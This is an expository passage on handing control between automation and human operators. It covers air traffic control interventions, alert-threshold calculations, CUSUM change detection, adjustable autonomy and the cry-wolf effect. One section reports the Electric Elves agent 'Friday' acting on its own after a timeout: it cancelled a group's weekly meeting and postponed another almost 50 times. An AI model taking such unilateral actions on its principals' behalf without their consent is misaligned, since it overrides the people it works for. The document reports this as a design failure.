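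Even so, moving the decision into a machine can do a lot of good. In 1974 the US Congress required airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system, which alerts crews who are flying dangerously close to terrain. Wiener and Curry report that pilots often denounced it for its frequent false alarms, yet crashes into terrain fell dramatically after it was introduced, both in the United States and worldwide. They do not separate its effect from that of other changes in the same years. This alarm could succeed despite a badly placed threshold because it concerns a single aircraft, the crew know what to do, and an unnecessary climb does little harm compared with hitting a mountain. By contrast, the controllers with the silent aircraft had many aircraft to consider and no agreed response.

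Dekker and Woods also object to alarms for a reason that better thresholds would not fix. The machine does the whole job until the alarm sounds, and then the person does. A controller may see exactly what is wrong with the machine's solution but be unable to change it without taking over completely. Dekker and Woods would prefer the machine to report continuously how difficult the task is for it.

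### Why experience may not reveal the right moment

Dekker and Woods doubt that controllers can learn through practice when to intervene, because a successful early intervention removes the evidence that it was needed. Suppose controllers intervene early in 100 situations, five of which would otherwise have become dangerous. All 100 end without incident, as they would have if the number of dangerous situations had been 50 or zero, so the controllers cannot tell from the results whether they are intervening too often.

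A late intervention is more informative but also more frightening. Dekker and Woods expect a close call to make controllers intervene earlier for a while. When nothing then goes wrong, they expect the restrictions to start looking excessive and controllers to drift back towards intervening late, until the next close call. They based this prediction on conversations with practitioners and did not follow any controllers over time to test it.

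Simulation could supply some of the missing evidence. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, replayed recorded exercises by trainee controllers in a digital model of UK airspace to check whether different instructors would grade them alike. An airline or control centre could use a similar model to replay a real situation without the controller's intervention and see how close the aircraft would have come to each other. The replay would be less reliable if the crews might have turned away on their own, because somebody would have to guess what they would have done.

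### What training can change

Dekker and Woods accept that controllers might improve marginally with practice, but claim that neither training nor experience can remove the central dilemma. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the controllers were new to the rules and there was no trained group to compare them with. The radar picture was also static, so the study could not measure how quickly evidence arrives or options disappear, and these rates determine whether there is a good moment to act.

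The lack of time pressure is harder to interpret. It makes the disagreement more striking, since experienced controllers could not find an acceptable intervention even with all the time they wanted. But the researchers had encouraged them to explore many possibilities, and a group of six can easily keep raising objections. A single controller watching aircraft converge would have to choose something, and might choose reasonably well.

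Bainbridge gives a better reason to expect limits to training: an instructor can simulate rare events and teach general strategies, but cannot simulate a fault nobody has thought of. Operators who deal with frequent alarms also get practice from their ordinary work. If free flight worked well, controllers would seldom intervene and get little such practice, so they would need more training than controllers do now.

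But existing training contains a partial answer. Carvell and colleagues describe the basic course at NATS, a British air traffic control provider, where trainees must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Trainees also learn to give instructions that should keep the aircraft apart even if they give no further instruction. For example, if one aircraft needs to climb through the altitude of another, the controller can first clear it to 1,000 feet below that altitude, then safely wait to see how the traffic develops.

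This technique weakens the third step of the argument, since time no longer runs out while the controller gathers evidence. But it works because the controller has already assigned each aircraft a safe path. Under free flight, the crews would have chosen their own paths and been able to change them, and the controller would only have supervised.

### Better prediction and other ways to divide the work

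Better prediction would help by providing evidence earlier, while more options remain, but how much it helps depends on what is uncertain. A sensor that did not rely on the silent aircraft's own equipment could have established its altitude, but the aircraft's destination depended on a decision the crew might not yet have made. Dekker and Woods note that radio failure procedures indicate only what a crew might do. Even a good forecast might give a 70% chance that the aircraft would divert to the nearest airport, and the controller would still have to decide whether the other 30% justified restricting everyone else.

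An early intervention that takes less of the controller's effort might help more, such as closing a block of airspace around the silent aircraft's possible paths. In another incident in the series, controllers found it easier to tell aircraft in general where not to go than to tell each one where to go. In the invented example, one broadcast could replace 20 separate instructions, provided that the system had a way to send it and the crews could find their own way around. An unnecessary closure would still cause delays, but it would not overwhelm the controller.

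Air traffic control has changed less than the planners of the 1990s expected. Carvell and colleagues state that no system in use automates controllers' decisions, and that current tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts without suggesting what to do. According to *Solution space path planning* (2026), few of the many algorithms for supporting controllers have come into use, because controllers have been reluctant to accept them. Most evidence about how controllers and automation share the work therefore comes from simulators.

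Some of that evidence bears on the objection to mixed control. In an experiment reported in *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation en-Route* (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021), six professional controllers could assign each flight to themselves or to automation. They delegated most flights, but only after giving them a direct path without conflicts, which resembles the technique that NATS teaches. They kept the flights that needed a change of altitude or an unusual route. The dissertation *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, which apparently describes the same experiment, adds that most of the controllers rejected the idea of giving automation a whole sector.

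So controllers do not always object to mixing human and automatic control in one airspace. These controllers had arranged the mixture in advance and knew where the automated flights were going, whereas the 1999 participants would have had to create one in a hurry, without knowing the crews' plans.

*Flight-Based Control Allocation* (De Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024), which draws partly on the same experiment, argues that dividing functions and tasks between a controller and automation may be the wrong approach, because it makes them act one after the other. It proposes dividing the flights instead. *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control* describes an algorithm that does this as aircraft arrive. The algorithm predicts how many other flights each aircraft will interact with and assigns the more complex cases to the controller. In simulations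 with real traffic data and a trial with two professional controllers, it did so consistently while keeping the workload balanced. The controller then handles the difficult flights from the start instead of taking them over halfway through. However, an apparently simple flight can still lose its radio after the algorithm has assigned it to the automation.

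## How to calculate where an alert threshold should lie

Engineers have to decide in advance when an alert should sound. They can calculate a good threshold if they know how often danger occurs, how fast it develops, how quickly people respond and how bad each kind of mistake is. An invented autopilot is the example here.

This autopilot corrects for gusts, which peak once a minute. At the peak, the correction averages 15% of the autopilot's control authority. The peaks follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones become steadily rarer:

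share of gusts that peak above T% = e^(−T/15)

About 14% of gusts need a correction of more than 30% of the autopilot's control authority, and 1.8% need more than 60%. Occasionally a real fault develops instead, and the correction it needs grows by 2% of control authority every second. The autopilot then reaches its limit after 50 seconds, a slightly faster build-up than on China Airlines Flight 006. The designer has to choose the level of correction at which the autopilot alerts the pilot.

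### Hits, misses and false alarms

A correction of 40% could come from a strong gust or from a fault that has been growing for 20 seconds, and nobody can tell which from that number alone. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals, deals with decisions of this kind. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate it with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease. In their illustration, healthy eyes have a pressure between 0 and 40 units and diseased eyes between 10 and 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. Wherever the doctor puts the threshold, there are four possible outcomes:

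| | Danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit | False alarm |
| No alert | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. For example, Swets and colleagues consider a radiologist who orders more tests when the estimated probability of breast cancer is above 5%. This radiologist catches 80 of every 100 cancers but also orders tests for 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might catch 95 cancers but lead to tests for 50 healthy women. To catch more cancers without testing more healthy women, the radiologist needs better evidence, such as a sharper image.

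The term "false alarm" covers two kinds of event, which the calculation treats the same. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, use it only for a random activation that the driver cannot explain, and call an alert "unnecessary" when the algorithm detects a hazard and the driver does not. A gust that pushes the autopilot to 65% causes an alert of the second kind, because the sensor measured the correction accurately.

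### The threshold that costs least

A designer should choose the threshold that minimises the total harm from errors rather than the number of errors. Suppose a fault begins in one minute out of every 1,000. An alarm that never sounds would be correct in 99.9% of minutes. An alarm with a 95% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate would be correct in only 98% of minutes, even though it is more useful.

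Swets and colleagues give the formula for doing so, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954. In simplified form, it is:

S = (probability of no danger ÷ probability of danger) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The alarm should sound when the evidence is at least S times as likely to arise in danger as in safety. S is the odds that a given minute is safe, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of a miss. Each harm is the difference in outcome between the wrong decision and the right one. If one minute in 1,000 is dangerous, the odds of safety are 999 to 1. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, S is about 1, and the alarm should sound as soon as the evidence favours danger at all. If a miss is only 100 times as harmful, S is about 10, and the evidence has to be much stronger.

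The inputs to the formula are hard to estimate. A company can count unnecessary alerts, but it may have seen very few real faults, and deciding how much worse a crash is than a moment's annoyance is a value judgement. The formula depends on the ratio of these harms rather than their absolute sizes, though, so a designer can also work backwards from an existing threshold to find the ratio it implies, and then ask whether anyone would defend that ratio.

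### Why most alerts about rare dangers are unnecessary

Even a good alarm produces mostly unnecessary alerts when danger is rare. Take the alarm with a 95% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 minutes it will produce 0.95 hits on average from the one dangerous minute, and about 20 false alarms from the 999 safe ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an alert is real:

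(0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) = 0.045

That is about 1 alert in 22. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) made this argument about cars, pointing out that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn drivers about collisions that were not going to happen, because collisions are so rare.

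A better hit rate hardly helps. Even if the alarm caught every fault, only 1 alert in 21 would be real. To make half the alerts real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

An alert may be worth responding to even when the chance of danger is low. Responding to all 22 alerts means 21 wasted responses and one useful one, which is worthwhile if failing to respond to a real fault does more than 21 times as much harm as a wasted response. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010) sets out this rule for deciding whether to act on an alert. However, the rule treats each alert separately, and operators who have had 21 wasted responses may react differently to the next alert.

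Botzer and colleagues also tested whether people can set a threshold well. They asked 72 engineering students to adjust an alarm that detected faulty products in a simulated factory. All the students knew how common faults were and what each outcome would earn or cost them. Some also saw the alarm's hit and false-alarm rates, and others saw the probability that a product was faulty when the alarm sounded and when it did not. No group found the best threshold, but the students who saw the probability of a fault came closest. In an earlier study by Lehto and colleagues, which Botzer and colleagues cite, participants moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, yet performed almost as well as people whose alarm adjusted itself optimally. So a modest error in the threshold may not matter much. An operator who wants to adjust an alarm's threshold should at least know what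 share of its alerts are real.

### Adding the time the operator needs

In basic signal detection theory, an alert one second before the limit is a hit, just like one 30 seconds before it. For a handback, it is better to count an alert as a miss if it comes too late for the operator to take over. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes the same trade-off between early and late alerts in collision warnings for drivers.

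If takeover times for the invented autopilot follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 8 seconds and a sigma (spread) of 0.6, then half the operators take over within 8 seconds, but about one in six needs more than 14.6 seconds.

| Threshold | Unnecessary alerts per hour | Time left in a real fault | Operators who are too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.1 | 35 s | 0.7% |
| 60% | 1.1 | 20 s | 6% |
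| 90% | 0.15 | 5 s | 78% |

The figures in the 60% row come from three short calculations:

- **Unnecessary alerts.** There are 60 gusts an hour, and 1.8% of them peak above 60%, which makes 1.1 alerts.
- **Time left.** The fault still has 40% of control authority to use up, at 2% per second, which takes 20 seconds.
- **Late operators.** The lognormal distribution puts 6% of takeover times above 20 seconds.

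Choosing a threshold from this table requires weighing late takeovers against unnecessary alerts. Suppose again that one fault begins every 1,000 minutes, and that a late takeover is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary alert. Over 1,000 minutes, the 60% threshold produces 18 unnecessary alerts and a 6.3% chance of a late takeover, which counts as another 63 alerts, for a total of about 82. The total is 142 for the 30% threshold and 786 for the 90% threshold. Of all the levels in between, a threshold of about 50% gives the lowest total, 64.

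If a late takeover were only 100 times as bad as an unnecessary alert, the best threshold would be about 65%. A tenfold change in this ratio therefore moves the threshold by only 15 percentage points. Among the three thresholds in the table, 60% is the best choice for any ratio from 22 to 2,000, so a designer who knows only that the ratio lies in that range can still rule out the other two.

The gust statistics need more care. If the average peak were 18% instead of 15%, the 60% threshold would give 2.1 unnecessary alerts an hour instead of 1.1, and the rate at the 90% threshold would almost triple. The rate at high thresholds depends on the strongest gusts, which engineers have recorded least often.

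The greatest weakness of this calculation is its assumption that every fault grows at 2% per second. If a fault grows at 10% per second, the thresholds leave the operator 7, 4 and 1 seconds. The 30% threshold, which was almost always early enough at 2% per second, is then too late for 59% of operators, and the 60% threshold is too late for 88%.

### Accumulating evidence over time

A threshold on the current correction does not take earlier readings into account, so a correction of 40% triggers the same response whether it has just jumped there or has been rising steadily for 20 seconds. Statisticians who work on quickest change detection look for rules that use the earlier readings to detect a change in a stream of data as soon as possible without raising too many false alarms.

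Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the field. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced. It works as follows:

1. Take a new reading and calculate how much more likely it is after a change than before one. The logarithm of that ratio is the evidence, which is positive if the reading favours a change and negative if it does not.
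2. Add the evidence to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Sound the alarm when the total reaches a set threshold.

As a formula, with W for the running total:

new W = the larger of 0 and (old W + evidence from the new reading)

Suppose normal readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises their average to 1. The evidence from each reading is then the reading minus 0.5.

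| Reading | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

None of these readings would be remarkable alone, but together they are evidence of a fault. Without the reset in step 3, a long quiet period would leave the total far below zero, and a new fault would have to cancel that deficit before the alarm could sound.

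After the change, the total rises by 0.5 per reading on average. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easy it is to tell two distributions apart. When false alarms are rare, the delay is approximately:

average delay = ln(average number of readings between false alarms) ÷ divergence

If the system allows one false alarm per 100 readings, the delay is ln(100) ÷ 0.5, or about 9 readings. If it allows one per 10,000, the delay is about 18. Doubling the delay from 9 to 18 readings therefore makes false alarms 100 times rarer, which is well worth doing if the system has time to wait. These are first-order estimates that are accurate only when false alarms are very rare, so the estimate of 9 is rougher than the estimate of 18.

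Smaller changes take much longer to detect, because the divergence depends on the square of the shift. Halving the shift to half a standard deviation raises the delay from 9 readings to about 37. Xie and colleagues give an example with a shift of only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see on a graph. CUSUM detected it after 60 readings. Halving the threshold would have made detection faster, but it would also have caused a false alarm well before the change.

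Page designed the CUSUM rule by intuition, and others later proved that it was a good one. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory, in 1971, of how to limit the worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are rare, and other statisticians later proved that a slightly modified version achieves it exactly.

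The proof relies on conditions that the invented autopilot breaks:

- **Independent readings.** A gust lasts for several seconds, so ten readings taken during it are largely the same evidence counted ten times. Measuring more often will not shorten the delay in proportion.
- **A known change.** *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025) gives the optimality result for the case where engineers know the distribution of readings after the change. They rarely know this for a fault that has never happened before.
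- **A sudden change.** The fault grows from nothing, so the first few seconds provide hardly any evidence. It takes 7.5 seconds just to reach 15%, the size of an average gust peak.

CUSUM is designed to keep the average detection delay short, but a handback has a deadline. A rule that usually detects the fault in 5 seconds but sometimes takes 45 may have a good average and still leave some operators with no chance to take over in time.

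### Predicting the time to the limit

The operator needs a certain number of seconds, so it makes sense for the alert to depend on seconds as well. If the autopilot can estimate how fast the correction is growing, it can predict when it will run out:

predicted time to limit = (100% − current correction) ÷ estimated growth per second

Suppose the alert sounds when this prediction falls to 20 seconds. A fault that grows at 2% per second triggers it at 60%, as before, but a fault that grows at any other rate triggers it at a different level.

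| Growth per second | Time left with an alert at 60% | Correction at a 20-second alert | Time left with a 20-second alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80 s | 90% | 20 s |
| 2% | 20 s | 60% | 20 s |
| 4% | 10 s | 20% | 20 s |
| 10% | 4 s | 0% | 10 s at most |

With the slow fault, an alert at the 60% threshold sounds a minute earlier than necessary, and the problem may resolve itself in that minute. With the 4% fault, the threshold alert leaves the operator 10 seconds and is too late for 35% of operators, while an alert based on the prediction leaves 20 seconds and is too late for 6%. The fastest fault lasts only 10 seconds, so even an instant alert would be too late for 35% of operators. That fault needs an automatic response, as Bainbridge argued for process plants.

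This table assumes perfect predictions. When the prediction is wrong, the time left after a 20-second alert is 20 seconds multiplied by the estimated growth rate and divided by the true one. If the autopilot underestimates the growth by 25%, the operator gets 15 seconds, and 15% of operators are too late. If it overestimates by 25%, the operator gets 25 seconds, and 3% are too late. The average of the two is 9%, compared with 6% for a perfect prediction, so the errors do not cancel out. The designer can compensate by alerting at a predicted 27 seconds, so that an operator still gets 20 seconds after a 25% underestimate, but this brings back some of the unnecessary alerts.

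A gust can also look like a very fast fault. If a gust raises the correction from 5% to 25% in four seconds, the correction appears to be growing at 5% per second, and the predicted time to the limit is 15 seconds. The alert sounds, even though this gust would not have triggered an alert with a fixed threshold of 30%.

Measuring growth over a longer period reduces the error but takes more time. Suppose each reading is off by about 5 percentage points, independently of the others. Five readings one second apart give the growth rate to within about 1.6 percentage points per second, which is hardly useful for a fault growing at 2% per second. Ten readings reduce the error to about 0.6 points per second, and twenty to about 0.2, but by the twentieth reading the fault has used up 38% of the autopilot's control authority.

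The prediction may also use the wrong limit, as the Comair aircraft's stall warning did after ice formed. If something similar reduced the invented autopilot's limit from 100% to 80%, 10 seconds would remain at the 60% mark instead of the predicted 20. A cautious design could combine the two rules, alerting when the predicted time runs short and also at a fixed level in case the prediction is wrong.

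### When a person checks the alert

So far we have assumed that the operator obeys the alert, but a pilot who gets one usually checks the instruments first. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, model this as two detectors in series. The alarm monitors the process, and after an alert the person examines the process and decides whether the alarm was right. Both receive imperfect information, and their errors are partly correlated.

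The arithmetic is simplest if the alarm's errors and the operator's are independent. Suppose the alarm has a 95% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, and the operator confirms 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones. Together they respond to 0.95 × 0.9, or 86%, of the dangers, and to 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%, of the safe periods. With one dangerous period in 1,000, about 1 intervention in 3 is justified, compared with 1 in 22 for the alarm alone. However, they miss more than 14% of the dangers, while the alarm alone misses 5%.

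The designer might respond by lowering the alarm's threshold and relying on the operator to reject the extra false alarms. Suppose the alarm now has a 99% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. If the operator checks as carefully as before, the two together catch 89% of dangers. But the operator now has to check about 100 alerts per 1,000 periods instead of 20. If the operator hurries as a result and confirms only 80% of real alerts, the two together catch 79% of dangers, which is less than before the threshold was lowered.

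Sorkin and Woods reach the same conclusion in general terms. Designers usually pick the threshold that gives the alarm alone the best balance of hits and false alarms, but they show that this is not the best threshold for the alarm and operator together. The best threshold depends on how busy the operator is and how the operator monitors the process. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites their analysis for the claim that the operator and alarm together may outperform the operator alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

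The model works best when the operator has a separate source of information. If the alarm and the pilot's display both rely on one faulty airspeed sensor, both will be wrong, and checking one against the other will help little. People also don't use alarms as the theory prescribes. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggested that operators rightly demand less evidence of danger after an alarm, but don't lower their threshold enough.

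Checking also takes time, which a comparison of hit and false-alarm rates leaves out. If the invented autopilot's operator spends 10 seconds checking before starting to take over, the 60% threshold leaves 10 seconds for the takeover instead of 20, and the share of late operators rises from 6% to 35%. At the 30% threshold, the share rises from 0.7% to only 3%. The time needed for checking is therefore a reason to alert earlier, even though the operator's workload is a reason to alert less often.

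### Choosing between the person and the machine

A designer can also ask whether the person or the machine should detect failures. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares the expected value of each option. The calculation requires the miss and false-alarm rates of the person and the machine, the probability of a failure, and the benefit or harm from each right or wrong decision.

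Suppose failures occur in one period out of 1,000. The machine misses 5% of failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of safe periods, while the person misses 20% but raises false alarms in only 0.5%. Per 1,000 periods, choosing the machine over the person avoids 0.15 misses but adds about 15 false alarms. The machine is the better choice if a miss is more than about 100 times as harmful as a false alarm.

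This is a sensible way to compare two designs before building either, but it assumes that the error rates will stay the same after the choice. Operators lose practice, as Bainbridge pointed out, so rates measured on practised operators will overstate how good a backup the person is. The comparison also gives one answer for the whole job, so it does not help an automated system decide, halfway through a problem, whether to keep waiting for a person who has not replied.

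### Planning a sequence of transfers

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system that gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software agent called Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found volunteers to give talks. If a user was running late for a meeting, Friday had to decide whether to tell the others, postpone the meeting or ask the user, who knew more but might not answer.

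In the first version, Friday learned from examples when to ask, then waited indefinitely for an answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. This led to new failures. One instance of Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out, and another postponed a meeting by five minutes almost 50 times.

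Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single transfer was too rigid, and that an agent should plan a sequence. They write A when the agent decides, H when it hands the decision to a human, and D when it takes an action that postpones the deadline, such as delaying the meeting. H(5)A means "ask the user, wait up to five minutes, then decide", and HDA means "ask, postpone if there is no answer, then decide". Each sequence has an expected value:

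expected value = average over possible response times of (quality of the decision − cost of waiting for it − cost of any postponement)

The agent chooses the sequence with the highest value. This requires estimates of how good each party's decisions are, how soon the person is likely to answer, how the harm from waiting grows, and how much harm and benefit a postponement brings.

Under the model, the agent, Friday, should take the decision back when the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's better judgement. In an invented example, the user's decision is worth 4 points more than Friday's, each minute of waiting loses half a point, and users at their desks take five minutes on average to reply. The expected loss from waiting is 2.5 points, so Friday should wait. If the chance of a reply in the next minute never changes, Friday should still wait after ten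 minutes of silence, because the expected remaining wait is still five minutes. A fixed time limit would be a mistake in this case. But if the others have now arrived and each minute of waiting loses 2 points, the expected loss is 10 points and Friday should decide.

Similarly, postponing is worthwhile if it prevents more harm from waiting than it causes. It helps most when the person is moderately likely to respond, because someone who almost always answers quickly does not need the extra time and someone who is unreachable will not use it. Scerri and colleagues also proved that no single number of postponements is best in all situations.

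They calculated the values of several sequences for typical meetings:

| Meeting and user | A | H | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Small meeting, active participant away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

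Asking and then deciding did at least as well as deciding alone, and asking without a way to take the decision back was always disastrous. The very large negative numbers come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, and they shouldn't be taken literally. The order of the other columns is more informative because it shows that, when the user is hard to reach, postponing is worth less than simply deciding.

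Ten people used the improved system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that it never repeated the first version's serious mistakes. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak because the users were a small research group that included the designers, and there was no comparison group. In separate simulations with random settings, the best plan included more than one transfer of control about 70% of the time.

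A postponing action can be very valuable in a physical handback. If the invented autopilot could halve the speed at which the fault grows when it alerts the pilot at 60%, the pilot would have 40 seconds instead of 20, and the share of late takeovers would drop from 6% to 0.4%. Cars can do something similar. In the sequence that Liang and colleagues describe, the car issues a takeover request and takes safety measures such as slowing down.

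Other parts of the model transfer less well. Scerri and colleagues assume that the agent can make an acceptable decision at any moment, which is why so many good plans end in A, but an autopilot that has used all its control authority can't do this. They also assume that the user's reply is correct, which is reasonable for a question about the user's own plans but not for a pilot who has only just noticed an unfamiliar emergency. The agent also needs to know how likely the person is to reply in their present circumstances. In Electric Elves, users took about five minutes to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device, so a plan that was right for one would have been badly wrong for the other.

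## What frequent unnecessary alerts do to operators

Calculations for setting an alert threshold usually assume that operators respond to the twentieth alert as they did to the first. If 19 unnecessary alerts have made an operator slower to respond, or inclined to do nothing, a low threshold no longer provides the extra seconds it was meant to. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Laboratory studies of students show a strong effect, but a large study of working air traffic controllers found none.

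### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

People depend on an alarm in two ways. Compliance means acting as the alarm recommends when it sounds, and reliance means getting on with something else while it is silent. A driver who reads while the car drives itself is relying on the alarm, and complies by taking the wheel when a takeover request sounds. Joachim Meyer, who drew this distinction, expected the two to be largely separate. He expected false alarms to reduce compliance, because an alarm becomes weaker evidence of a problem, and misses to reduce reliance, because silence becomes weaker evidence that all is well.

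*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared how false alarms and missed failures affected 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that had been made hard to read. The student had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 safe trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

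| Alarm | Time to respond to a failure when the alarm sounded | Ability to tell failures from safe trials (d′, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students with the miss-prone alarm responded at once when it sounded, but they spent more of the silent periods checking the gauge and tracked the target less accurately. This is roughly what Meyer's distinction predicts.

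Students who had heard many false alarms took longer to respond to a correct alarm than students with no alarm at all, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked the target badly while the alarm was silent, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 for students with the miss-prone alarm and roughly 100 to 130 for the other two groups. (The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance.) Their poor tracking is odd because their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded.

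Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. False alarms are more conspicuous than misses, so people may conclude that the alarm is bad. The extra alarms also interrupt the tracking more often. Or people may read the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and with about eight students in each group, it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effects. Still, it suggests that if a designer lowers a threshold to avoid misses, operators may not relax as much as a miss-free alarm should allow.

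### The cry-wolf effect

False alarms can lead people to respond slowly to later alarms or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate roughly to the share of alarms that were true, a habit known as probability matching. The rest answered either all of the alarms or none. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind that paper, reports that the alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the main task also modestly changed the response rate.

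Probability matching, or answering alarms about as often as they are true, is a poor strategy for an operator who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, an operator who ignores them all makes the right decision 75% of the time, while one who answers a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). If missing a danger is more than three times as bad as responding unnecessarily, the best policy is to answer every alarm. Matching never beats the better of ignoring every alarm or answering every alarm. A designer who sets a low alarm threshold because misses are so harmful may therefore get an operator who matches and skips most of the alarms.

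An average response rate can also hide large differences between people. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which 256 participants ran a simulated chemical plant while an alarm flagged containers of faulty product. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. Those whose alarms were only 10% true answered about 16% of them on average, which looks like probability matching. But among the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly every alarm, three answered nearly every one, and the other 16 answered only some. Operators in a control room may therefore answer half the alarms on average even though some of them answer almost none.

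Ignoring the alarms was reasonable in that experiment, because participants lost the same number of points for either kind of mistake and ignoring an alarm left more time for other paid work. An operator who reasoned the same way in a real plant would be dangerous.

### Alerts in real control centres

Air traffic controllers have software that alerts them when two aircraft are on course to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined the aircraft tracks around 495 of these alerts. Overall, 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58%. A cry-wolf effect would have led controllers in centres with more false alerts to ignore more true alerts or respond to them more slowly. Controllers in those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts, and responses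 were no slower. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference version covering five facilities, adds that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often where false alerts were more common.

An unanswered alert is poor evidence that a controller has stopped paying attention to alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, and that many were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) used the length of alerts and the timing of responses to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres were a nuisance, along with 91% of warnings about aircraft flying too low. A controller who leaves such an alert unanswered may have correctly judged that it needed no response.

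The controllers and the students had almost the same rate of false alerts, so that rate does not explain why they behaved so differently. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 32 of the 72 alarms in the false-alarm group were false, or 44%. A more likely explanation is that the controllers were already following the traffic. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared, so they had already dealt with the conflict. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied on the alerts more but complied with them less.

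The study is of limited use to a designer of handbacks because the controllers were already following the traffic, whereas a driver who is reading has no picture of the traffic against which to judge an alert. The study also compared centres rather than changing the alert rate in one of them, and no centre had an alert that was almost always wrong. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), which examines 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African upper airspace, warns that controllers may start to ignore alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as the system's other alarms.

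### When the operator can check

Manzey and colleagues' other three experiments test part of this explanation directly. In the second, participants had the same unreliable alarms but could open an image that showed whether a container was really faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not do their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, participants checked most alarms, nobody ignored nearly all of them, and they made the right decision after 98% of alarms.

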